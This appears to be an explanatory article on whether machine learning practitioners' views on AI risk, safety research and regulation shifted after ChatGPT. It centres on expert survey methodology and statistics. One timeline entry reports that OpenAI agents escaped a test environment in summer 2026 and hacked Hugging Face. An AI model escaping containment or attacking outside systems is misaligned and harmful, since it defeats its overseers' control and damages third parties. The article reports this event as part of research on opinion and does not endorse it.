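# How machine learning practitioners' views on AI risk and regulation changed after ChatGPT

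## Who the practitioners are and how a change in their views can be measured

Machine learning practitioners are the engineers and researchers who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union had begun to consider how to regulate AI. Practitioners' views on the dangers became a political matter, since people on every side of the argument cite them as experts. Practitioners also have some leverage of their own. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google then decided not to renew the contract (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

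Whether practitioners' views have changed since ChatGPT depends largely on which view is measured. The best-known series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), questioned authors of machine learning papers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), respondents in 2022 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060, while those in 2023 gave even odds by 2047. The median estimate of the chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly for humanity, for instance through human extinction, was 5% in both surveys.

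### Practitioners and safety specialists

A practitioner is someone whose main work is building or researching machine learning systems, in industry or at a university. A safety specialist is someone whose main work is studying or reducing the risks of AI. These definitions are based on people's jobs rather than their opinions, so a practitioner may fear AI more than a safety specialist does. Some jobs do not fit clearly into one group.

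Anthropic is a frontier company, one of a handful, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. It advertises both kinds of job in the same department. Its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* works on the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. The job includes model design and training runs that use thousands of chips at once. This is capability work, and whoever does it is a practitioner, although Anthropic describes the job as contributing to safe and trustworthy AI and hopes for applicants with "ambitious goals for AI safety".

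Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* describes a job studying trained models to find out which of their internal calculations produce which behaviour. Anthropic says it does this work because such understanding is the most robust way to make advanced systems safe, which puts the job among the safety specialists. But everyone on the team also writes code and runs experiments on large models, and the team works with the pretraining group on one project. A university researcher might do nearly identical work out of curiosity about neural networks, and would count as a practitioner.

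Practitioners also include engineers who build products on models that others trained. *What 1,000+ Job Descriptions Reveal About the AI Engineer Role in 2026*, an analysis of job advertisements, uses "AI engineer" to mean a person responsible for designing, evaluating and running systems built on general-purpose models. Under 2% of the posts with that title involved traditional machine learning. Many of these engineers will never train a large model or publish a paper, so a survey that finds its respondents through conference papers will miss them. Zhang and colleagues, who recruited from two conferences, acknowledged that their sample may underrepresent product-focused researchers in industry.

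The two groups often appear together in public debate. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. He had worked on pretraining, according to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a commentary newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him, leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier companies, include OpenAI's chief scientist and a Google vice-president for AI safety.

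Surveys reported as the views of "AI experts" can differ widely in how many respondents have a background in AI safety. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), about 38% of the 76 respondents did. For ESPAI, AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, gives a rough upper limit of 10.3% in its *FAQ*, because that was the share of respondents who said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

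### Four attitudes that are easy to run together

ESPAI respondents estimate the probability of a disaster as a percentage. The disaster is usually that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, and the chance of this can be called extinction-level risk.

Asking how much concern a danger warrants is less precise. In 2023, 86% of the ESPAI respondents who saw a list of eleven scenarios said that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues note that such an answer may mean that the scenario is likely, disastrous, or both, and that their data cannot separate these. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity.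 Part of the gap may come from the method, since experts chose their top concerns from the whole list but rated severity only for risks in their own field.

Support for safety research is a separate view that has changed on its own. The share of ESPAI respondents who wanted society to prioritize it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, while the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not increase. An engineer may want more safety research simply because a model that invents facts or fails on unusual inputs is a bad product.

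Views on whether governments should regulate AI, or slow it down, depend on what people think of both governments and AI. A practitioner who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction may still oppose a bill because she distrusts the agency that would enforce it. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations scored above 2 and the European Union 1.98, while researchers in the United States gave their own country's military 0.73. In the same survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication, which would not require a law.

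Even "slowing down" covers several positions. ESPAI asked in 2023 which global pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, but did not specify who would set that pace. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support work on tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, and a person can sign it without wanting those tools used yet.

### Events from ChatGPT to autumn 2026

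The 2026 dates come from Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), Huamani's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026).

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4; the Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
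- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047.
- September 2025: He signs a narrower law, SB 53.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes its Statement on Superintelligence.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI's agents escape a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.
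- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* appears.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation.
- 12–13 September 2026: The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI call for a slowdown.

### What would count as a shift

Asking the same kind of people the same question at two dates gives the clearest evidence that a group's views have changed. Comparisons that appear to do this often use different questions or survey different kinds of people.

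The wording of a survey question sometimes changes between rounds. In 2019, 68% of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues said that AI safety deserved more priority, a share they put at 47% in 2016, but they had changed the definition of AI safety. The 2016 version described research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, and gave long-term existential risk as one example. The 2019 version described making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends, which few engineers would oppose. Zhang and colleagues warned that the definitions might explain the difference, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own. The 2022 survey returned to the original wording and also found 68%, so support did rise after 2016, and nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT.

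Sometimes poll results differ because the polls surveyed different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. These figures mostly compare voters with students, so they don't show that agreement fell sharply over time.

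ESPAI's 2022 round closed on 3 August, and the next ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both open letters of 2023 came out between the two rounds. Even if the rounds are well matched, the surveys alone do not show which of these events, if any, changed anyone's views.

### Framing, non-response and composition

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than by what people believe. ESPAI measures one directly by splitting its respondents at random. Half name the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half estimate the probability that it will arrive by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first wording implied a 50% chance of machines outdoing humans at every task within 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, cite a more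 extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

This distorts a single figure more than a comparison between years. If a question inflates every answer by four points in both years, the difference between the years stays the same. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from AI researchers that the framing of ESPAI's questions, together with funding from organisations that promote effective altruism (a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk), skews the results towards alarm. If the critics are right, the 5% is too high, but the survey may still have detected any rise or fall.

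Non-response bias occurs when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. In a field of 1,000 researchers, for example, 200 might be worried about AI. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply, the survey collects 60 worried answers and 80 others, so 43% of respondents are worried, compared with 20% of the field. The overall response rate in this example is 14%, close to the 15% in the 2023 ESPAI.

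Some people refuse to answer surveys because of their opinions. Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when human-level machines would arrive for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and one conference speaker declined to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by personal email, and got three more replies. Those replies did not suggest that the other non-respondents expected a later date, but three are too few to settle the question.

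ESPAI's organisers keep the invitation vague and compare the people who respond with those who do not. For the 2016 round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, collected demographic data on 399 researchers who had not replied. They could rule out a large bias from the traits they measured, but acknowledged that they could not rule out a large bias from unmeasured traits, which include opinions about AI risk.

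A comparison over time is distorted when the bias grows or shrinks between surveys. Suppose a year of headlines about extinction makes worried researchers more likely to reply, so that 40% of them answer instead of 30%, while the response rate among other researchers stays the same. The share of respondents who are worried would then rise from 43% to 50%, even though opinion in the field had not changed.

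A composition effect is a change in a group's average view that comes from who joins or leaves it. Suppose 20% of the 1,000 people in a field are worried, and another 1,000 people join, 40% of whom are worried. The worried share rises to 30% (600 of 2,000), though nobody has changed their mind. A composition effect can also hide a change in the opposite direction. If 50 of the 200 worried original members had stopped worrying in the meantime, the share among original members would have fallen to 15%, but the share for the whole field would still have risen to 27.5%. Departures also have an effect. When a worried researcher resigns from a frontier company, the average level of worry among its remaining staff falls slightly.

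ESPAI had this problem when it expanded from authors at two conferences in 2022 to authors at six venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors at the old and new venues, so the wider invitation list probably did not distort the comparison between years. The 2023 survey invited people who had published in 2022, so it includes few people who entered the field because of ChatGPT. Any effect of their arrival would appear only in later surveys.

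A composition effect is still a real change in the field. Someone predicting how many engineers will sign a petition doesn't need to know whether the worried ones changed their minds or were already worried when they joined the field, but someone studying whether events and arguments change minds does.

### What each kind of evidence can detect

A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, distinguishes practitioners who changed their views from newcomers who already held different ones. Zhang and colleagues called for panel studies of AI researchers in 2021, but most of the evidence about practitioners comes from other sources.

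| Kind of evidence | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys of conference authors | A change in the average answer to a fixed question | Whether individuals changed their minds; the views of engineers who do not publish |
| Single surveys | How opinion divides at one date, for example between industry and academia | Any change over time |
| Open letters | Which named people endorsed a text in public | How many colleagues read it and declined |
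| The dispute over SB 1047 | Which arguments practitioners made about a concrete law | The balance of opinion among those who kept out of it |
| Statements and resignations by company staff | What some insiders believe, and what they will give up for it | The views of colleagues who stay silent |
| Online forums | Reactions to an event within hours | Who is a practitioner, since most users are anonymous |
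| Conference debates and programmes | What organisers and authors treat as a serious subject | Private opinion |
| Interviews and persuasion tests | Whether a given argument moves a given person | Whether the change lasts, unless someone asks again later |
| Panels | Individual changes of mind | The views of people who enter the field after the panel starts |

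## Repeated surveys of conference authors

ESPAI ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Only the 2023 survey came after ChatGPT, so the before-and-after comparison rests on the last two surveys, which were about fourteen months apart. In the later one, respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task much earlier than respondents had in 2022, but estimates of the danger stayed about the same or, on one question, fell.

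### The rounds

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and ESPAI's organisers find respondents in the author lists of the most selective ones. Up to 2022 they used only two: NeurIPS, short for Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, which brought in people from more AI specialties.

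| Round | Whom the organisers invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| Summer 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | about 17% |
| October 2023 | All authors with a traceable email address who published at the six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2016 numbers come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the 2022 response rate comes from AI Impacts. For 2023, the team collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered $50 for taking part to 1,003 randomly chosen authors but not to another 1,003. Authors offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody.

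The table shows total respondents, but the software gave most questions to a random 5% to 50% of them to keep the survey short. In 2023, for example, 1,714 people answered the main question about dates and 675 answered the question about the best pace of progress.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 and in October 2025 still said the results were coming soon. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a prediction market on the survey's next median, and in March 2026 its creator extended the deadline to wait for the results. The newest published answers in the series therefore date from October 2023, before the dispute over SB 1047.

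The next table compares the main answers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is ESPAI's term for unaided machines that outperform human workers at every task. A dash means that Grace and colleagues give no comparable figure.

| Item | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | later than 2116 | 2164 | 2116 |
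| Chance that HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad": median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The same: mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share of respondents who put that chance at 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment: median | – | 5% | 5% |
| The same: mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance of this through failure to control AI: median | – | 10% | 10% |
| The same: mean | – | 20.5% | 19.4% |
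| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Preferred pace of AI progress: slower / as now / faster | – | – | 35% / 27% / 38% |

### Earlier dates

The dates in the table combine all respondents' forecasts. Each respondent gives three points, for instance a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's points, average the curves, and take the year when the average reaches 50%. They include respondents who answer "never" by entering 100 million years.

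The forecast for HLMI barely changed in the six years up to 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. In little more than a year after that, it moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for the automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Counted from the date of each survey, the expected wait fell by about 35% in both cases, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation.

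Forecasts for particular skills changed far less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, in both rounds. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the forecasts had less room to move, but a year is still a small revision after the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents seem to have changed their general sense of the field's pace more than their judgement of when machines would manage particular tasks.

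In 2023, one way of asking for a date produced an estimate of 17 years and the other 34, a wider gap than the change between the rounds. Both estimates are shorter than the 37 years that the two wordings combined produced in 2022, so the move towards earlier dates holds for either wording.

In all three rounds, respondents forecast that full automation of occupations would come more than sixty years after HLMI. The gap was 69 years in 2023. These forecasts seem inconsistent because a job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. No individual had to contradict themselves, however, because the organisers asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause of the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major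 disruption. The question about occupations follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through real jobs may make people more cautious. Some may also picture employers actually replacing their staff, although the question asks only what machines could do.

Critics can fairly take the contradiction as a sign that neither date is a dependable forecast. AI Impacts largely agrees. It lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and it keeps asking the question in several ways so that readers can see the problem. The contradiction matters less for a study of how views changed, because respondents asked about tasks and those asked about occupations both gave earlier dates in 2023. The change in the occupations forecast was statistically significant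 in the one wording the team tested.

Forecasts of what would happen after HLMI hardly changed. Some researchers expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. In 2023, 299 ESPAI respondents judged a version of this argument, that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. 53% of them gave it about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. The median answer was in the 41–60% band, as in 2016 and 2022. The median estimate for the chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI was 20% in all three rounds.

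### Median and mean estimates of risk

The 5% figure in most press reports is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. The mean, or average, is higher than the median when most people give small answers and a few give very large ones.

If ten hypothetical respondents put the chance of human extinction at 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75%, the median is 5%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5. The mean is 16.2%, more than three times as high. ESPAI's 2023 answers about AI advances causing extinction had the same median and mean. Either figure can defensibly be called the average researcher's estimate, depending on which average the speaker has in mind.

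A change of mind can also move the mean without moving the median. If the three least worried people in the example all moved up to 5%, the median would stay at 5% and the mean would rise to 17.5%. If instead the most worried person came down from 75% to 25%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would drop to 11.2%.

An unusual number of respondents answer the extinction question with exactly 5%. AI Impacts cites this in response to the charge that unconcerned researchers abandon the survey halfway. If the least concerned 5% had dropped out, and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. This is a good reply to the charge, but the same clustering means that a fair number of people could become more or less worried without changing the median. A median of 5% in every round since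 2016 is therefore weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

The means are more sensitive, but they come with sampling error, the chance variation that arises because a survey reaches only some of the people in a field. The extinction question shows how much this matters. In 2022, 149 people answered it, with a mean of 15.7% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are scattered) of 22.1 points. In 2023, 1,321 people answered, with a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers:

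- 2022: 22.1 / √149 = 1.81 points
- 2023: 23 / √1,321 = 0.63 points
- Difference between the years: √(1.81² + 0.63²) = 1.92 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.8 points. The measured rise was 0.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 4.3. This rules out a surge in fear of extinction after ChatGPT, at least among people who write conference papers and answer surveys, but not a modest change in either direction. Using the full samples of 738 and 2,778 would give a margin of 1.8 points and make the result look twice as precise as it is. The question about failure to control AI went to 162 people in 2022 and 661 in 2023, and its fall from 20.5% to 19.4% is also well within the margin of error.

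On the remaining question, concern fell. Grace and colleagues asked nearly all respondents to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The mean for "extremely bad" dropped from 14% among 559 people in 2022 to 9% among 2,704 in 2023. Sampling error cannot explain the 5-point drop. The margin of error would be about 3 points even if the standard deviations were 34.7 in 2022 and 28.6 in 2023, the largest possible for answers between 0 and 100 with those means.

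The fall is harder to interpret. The mean probability of extreme outcomes in general, good or bad, went down slightly, which looks more like a shift towards moderate expectations than a decline in worry. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions between the rounds, which can affect answers. The questions that name extinction directly showed no such drop. The safest reading is that a year of open letters and headlines about extinction did not raise these researchers' estimates of the risk.

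This result is compatible with the thirteen-year shift in dates. The question about long-run effects tells people to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and the extinction questions asked in both years set no deadline. Someone who now expects a dangerous machine in 2047 instead of 2060 can therefore give the same answer as before. Many safety specialists would say that having less time to prepare increases the danger, but the answers do not show that many respondents reasoned this way.

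In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, so the answers do not divide researchers into two camps. It is also unclear which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind. The direct questions refer to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other catastrophes, and in the organisers' experience AI researchers often worry more about problems other than extinction.

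### Safety research, pace and governance

Support for safety research rose by 21 points, but 19 of those points came before ChatGPT. The later change, from 68% to 70%, may be due to chance, because its margin of error would be about 4 points even if all 738 respondents in 2022 had answered this question. The earlier rise is much too large to be due to chance, since the margin would be about 13 points even with only 100 answers in each round. ESPAI therefore does not support the claim that ChatGPT made researchers more supportive of safety research.

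The surveys do not show what caused the rise, but part of it may reflect a change in who responded. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many 2022 respondents had probably entered the field after the 2016 round. Distinguishing this effect from people changing their minds requires a study that surveys the same people repeatedly, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

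The question asks how much society should prioritise safety research compared with how much it does now, so the baseline can change between surveys. If safety work expanded between 2022 and 2023, a person who answered "more" both times wanted a larger total the second time. In 2023, 34% chose "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same" and 8% "less" or "much less".

In this round, some respondents saw the old definition of safety research, and others saw a version with an added example about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. This suggests that adding an example of a familiar, present-day problem does not by itself persuade many people. The comparison does not explain the 2019 result of Zhang and colleagues, who had replaced the whole definition.

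Researchers can support more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. The organisers showed respondents a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Of the 1,322 people who judged its importance, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% of those asked about its difficulty thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. These views are consistent if, for example, a practitioner thinks the problem is real but that nobody can make progress on it until the relevant systems exist.

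Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and 16% "not much" or "hardly at all". The question did not specify whose concerns, but the organisers suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public. The answers are consistent with a profession that takes the possibility of disaster seriously but dislikes how outsiders talk about it.

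The 2023 respondents split almost evenly on whether AI progress should be faster or slower. Asked which global rate over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 4.8% chose much slower, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster. "Faster" led "slower" by under 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so either side may have been larger in the field as a whole. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Unlike ESPAI, that survey offered stopping as an answer, so the two results do not form a trend.

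ESPAI's published results for 2023 do not cover whether governments should regulate AI or whom researchers trust to do it. The closest to an earlier measurement is a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which asked 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors about trust and pre-publication review. Without a later round of the same questions, those answers cannot show whether researchers' trust in governments or AI companies has since risen or fallen.

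### Differences between groups of respondents

Forecasts differed most clearly by where respondents had studied. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents did, and they gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Invited authors with these degrees were 84% as likely to take part as the average invited author. AI Impacts concludes that a representative survey would have produced earlier dates and higher risks, the opposite of what the survey's critics suspect. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Since women made up only about a tenth of those invited, their lower participation cannot have changed the overall figures much.

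The median estimate of existential risk was at least 5% in both industry and academia, the only measure on which AI Impacts compares the two groups. The median was also at least 5% among people who had studied in each of the United States, Europe and Asia. The comparison is coarse because many answers were clustered at 5%, which could hide a real difference between company researchers and professors.

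Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This bears on the criticism that the survey attracts people who already worry about AI, because these respondents had at most discussed the topic a few times and are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher answers. A single survey cannot show whether reading about the dangers makes people more worried or worried people read more about them.

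Seniority had a small effect. AI Impacts compared the share of each group that put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Among all respondents it was 57.8%, and among those with more than 10,000 citations 56.3%. Time in the field made more of a difference:

| Time in current field | Gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 5 years or more | 54.4% |
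| 10 years or more | 51.4% |
| 20 years or more | 48.0% |

People with less than five years in their field must therefore have been above the average, probably a little over 60%. AI Impacts treats such differences as minor, which is reasonable if the worry is that busy senior researchers failed to reply. The pattern matters more for later surveys, because if newcomers keep arriving with somewhat greater concern, the average will rise even if the people already in the field don't change their views. The data do not show whether newcomers keep their views as they gain experience.

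### Who answers the survey

The best-known press criticism appeared in Scientific American in early 2024, after newspapers had reported the 5% figure. Besides the complaints about framing and funding, it covered the small numbers of respondents behind the results and the choice of conferences. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell objected that the organisers had left out the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, whose authors study AI's current harms to people.

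The criticism that few people answered the extinction questions is partly a misunderstanding. The question about extinction within a hundred years received 655 answers, less than a quarter of the sample, because the survey software sent the other respondents to one of two similar questions. AI Impacts counts 95% of respondents as having answered one of the three versions, and 97% as having answered the separate question about extremely bad outcomes. The criticism has more force for 2022, when each of the two extinction questions had about 150 respondents.

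Only 15% of the authors whom the team reached took part, which is low in absolute terms. AI Impacts defends the rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response was 26% but surveys of more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. It also points to the 4% response to a later University College London survey of AI researchers. But a normal response rate can still leave room for bias, and it matters more whether people could tell from the invitation what the survey was about.

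The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it linked to earlier rounds, and some recipients would have recognised the organisers. In 2022 the team had tried sending invitations under various affiliations and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI. They found no systematic effect on response rates, though AI Impacts admits that this was not a careful experiment. About 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

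Some people do decline the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 the organisers gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two had declined partly because they expected such research to increase support for slowing AI down and to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Twelve volunteers cannot show how common that motive is, but they do show that it exists among people who fear extinction less, whose absence would push the survey's estimates up.

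AI Impacts says in response to criticism of its funding that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents. The organisers think it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please the donors. This answers the suggestion that the survey was deliberately slanted, but not the subtler complaint that people who care about extinction will think of more questions about it.

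Another objection is that ESPAI's respondents may write 5% to mean "hardly any chance". The college graduates whose estimates varied so widely with the wording gave the lower ones after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts answers that a person with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a slip. It also knows of no other study that found such a large effect. These points reasonably support the order of magnitude of the estimate, but they give no reason to treat 5% as exact.

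The venues added in 2023 are a minor concern, since their authors held much the same opinions as the others. Mitchell's objection can't be tested with the survey's data, because no round sampled authors at the ethics conferences. Their absence limits how far ESPAI's results apply to "AI researchers" as a whole, but it can't explain a change between rounds, since every round left them out.

A change in which researchers chose to respond could shift the estimates even if nobody changed their mind. If the two open letters of 2023 made worried researchers more likely to respond, that would have raised the estimates of risk. The mean for extremely bad outcomes fell, so extra replies from worried researchers cannot explain the change, and any such replies would have hidden part of a larger fall. The letters may equally have irritated sceptics into responding for the first time, in which case some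 of the fall came from new respondents rather than from changes of opinion. The team's checks on the 2023 respondents covered traits such as gender and region, which cannot show which of the two happened.

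## Single surveys on worries, regulation and the pace of development

ESPAI's organisers ask researchers mainly for dates and probabilities. Other teams have asked what researchers worry about most, what they expect of regulators and how fast they want AI to develop. Each of these teams ran its survey once, and no two asked the same kind of people the same question, so their results cannot be combined to show a trend.

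### Language researchers before ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field's researchers in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language and on the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that does most tasks at least as well as people.

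A 2023 news digest, Improve the News' *Survey*, reported the results of a survey conducted before ChatGPT existed. Of the respondents, 36% believed that AI could lead to a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, nearly three quarters believed that it could soon bring revolutionary social change, and 41% favoured regulation. The digest presented these figures as part of the argument over pausing AI development, and a reader could easily have taken them for a reaction to ChatGPT.

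A researcher can agree that a catastrophe could happen while putting its probability at 1% or at 50%. The 36% is therefore not an estimate of risk and can't sensibly be compared with ESPAI's median. Fear of catastrophe was also not the only reason for wanting regulation, because even if all of the 36% wanted it, at least another 5% of respondents favoured it without agreeing that AI could cause a disaster of that size.

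The survey is called a "metasurvey" because respondents also predicted how their colleagues would answer. If 30% of researchers agree with a statement but the typical guess is 60%, researchers are misjudging their colleagues' views. Michael and colleagues found several such errors. Researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, were useful. They also overestimated how many believed that scaling, meaning larger models trained on more data, could solve real-world problems. They underestimated support for linguistic structure, for inductive bias (assumptions built into a model's design before it sees any data) and for work with other disciplines.

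In 2022, language researchers overestimated their field's confidence in scaling. This mistake matters most for views on risk, because many forecasts of rapid progress assume that scaling will continue to work. It also means that even a well-connected practitioner's account of what "everyone in the field" thinks is rather weak evidence.

Misjudging colleagues can also make opinion appear to change. Researchers who wrongly believe that their colleagues find talk of catastrophe ridiculous may keep quiet about their own fears. When a few prominent people speak up, others learn that their fears are shared and speak up too. Outsiders then see a sudden shift, although no one's private view has changed. It is uncertain whether this happened in 2023. The misjudgements that Michael and colleagues emphasised concerned technical questions, and researchers may have judged one another's fears more accurately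 than one another's opinions of benchmarks.

### Who answered the University College London survey

A team at University College London (UCL) ran the largest survey of AI researchers since ChatGPT's release. The team collected answers in the summer of 2024, published a first report in 2025 and published a paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It found respondents differently from ESPAI's organisers, as the table shows.

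| | UCL survey | ESPAI's latest published round |
|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Papers in four AI categories on the preprint site arXiv, January 2020 to February 2024 | Papers at five selective conferences and in one journal in 2022 |
| People invited | 99,516, chosen at random from 165,226 authors | 18,459, all the authors with a working address |
| Payment | None | $50 |
| Dates | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | 5 to 24 October 2023 |
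| Respondents | 4,260 analysed | 2,778 |
| Respondents as a share of those invited | 4.3% | 15% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited, and the final analysis includes only the 4,260 who finished and ticked a consent box. AI Impacts quotes a rate of 4% for this survey, which is close to the share of invitees in the final analysis and is fairer to compare with ESPAI's 15%.

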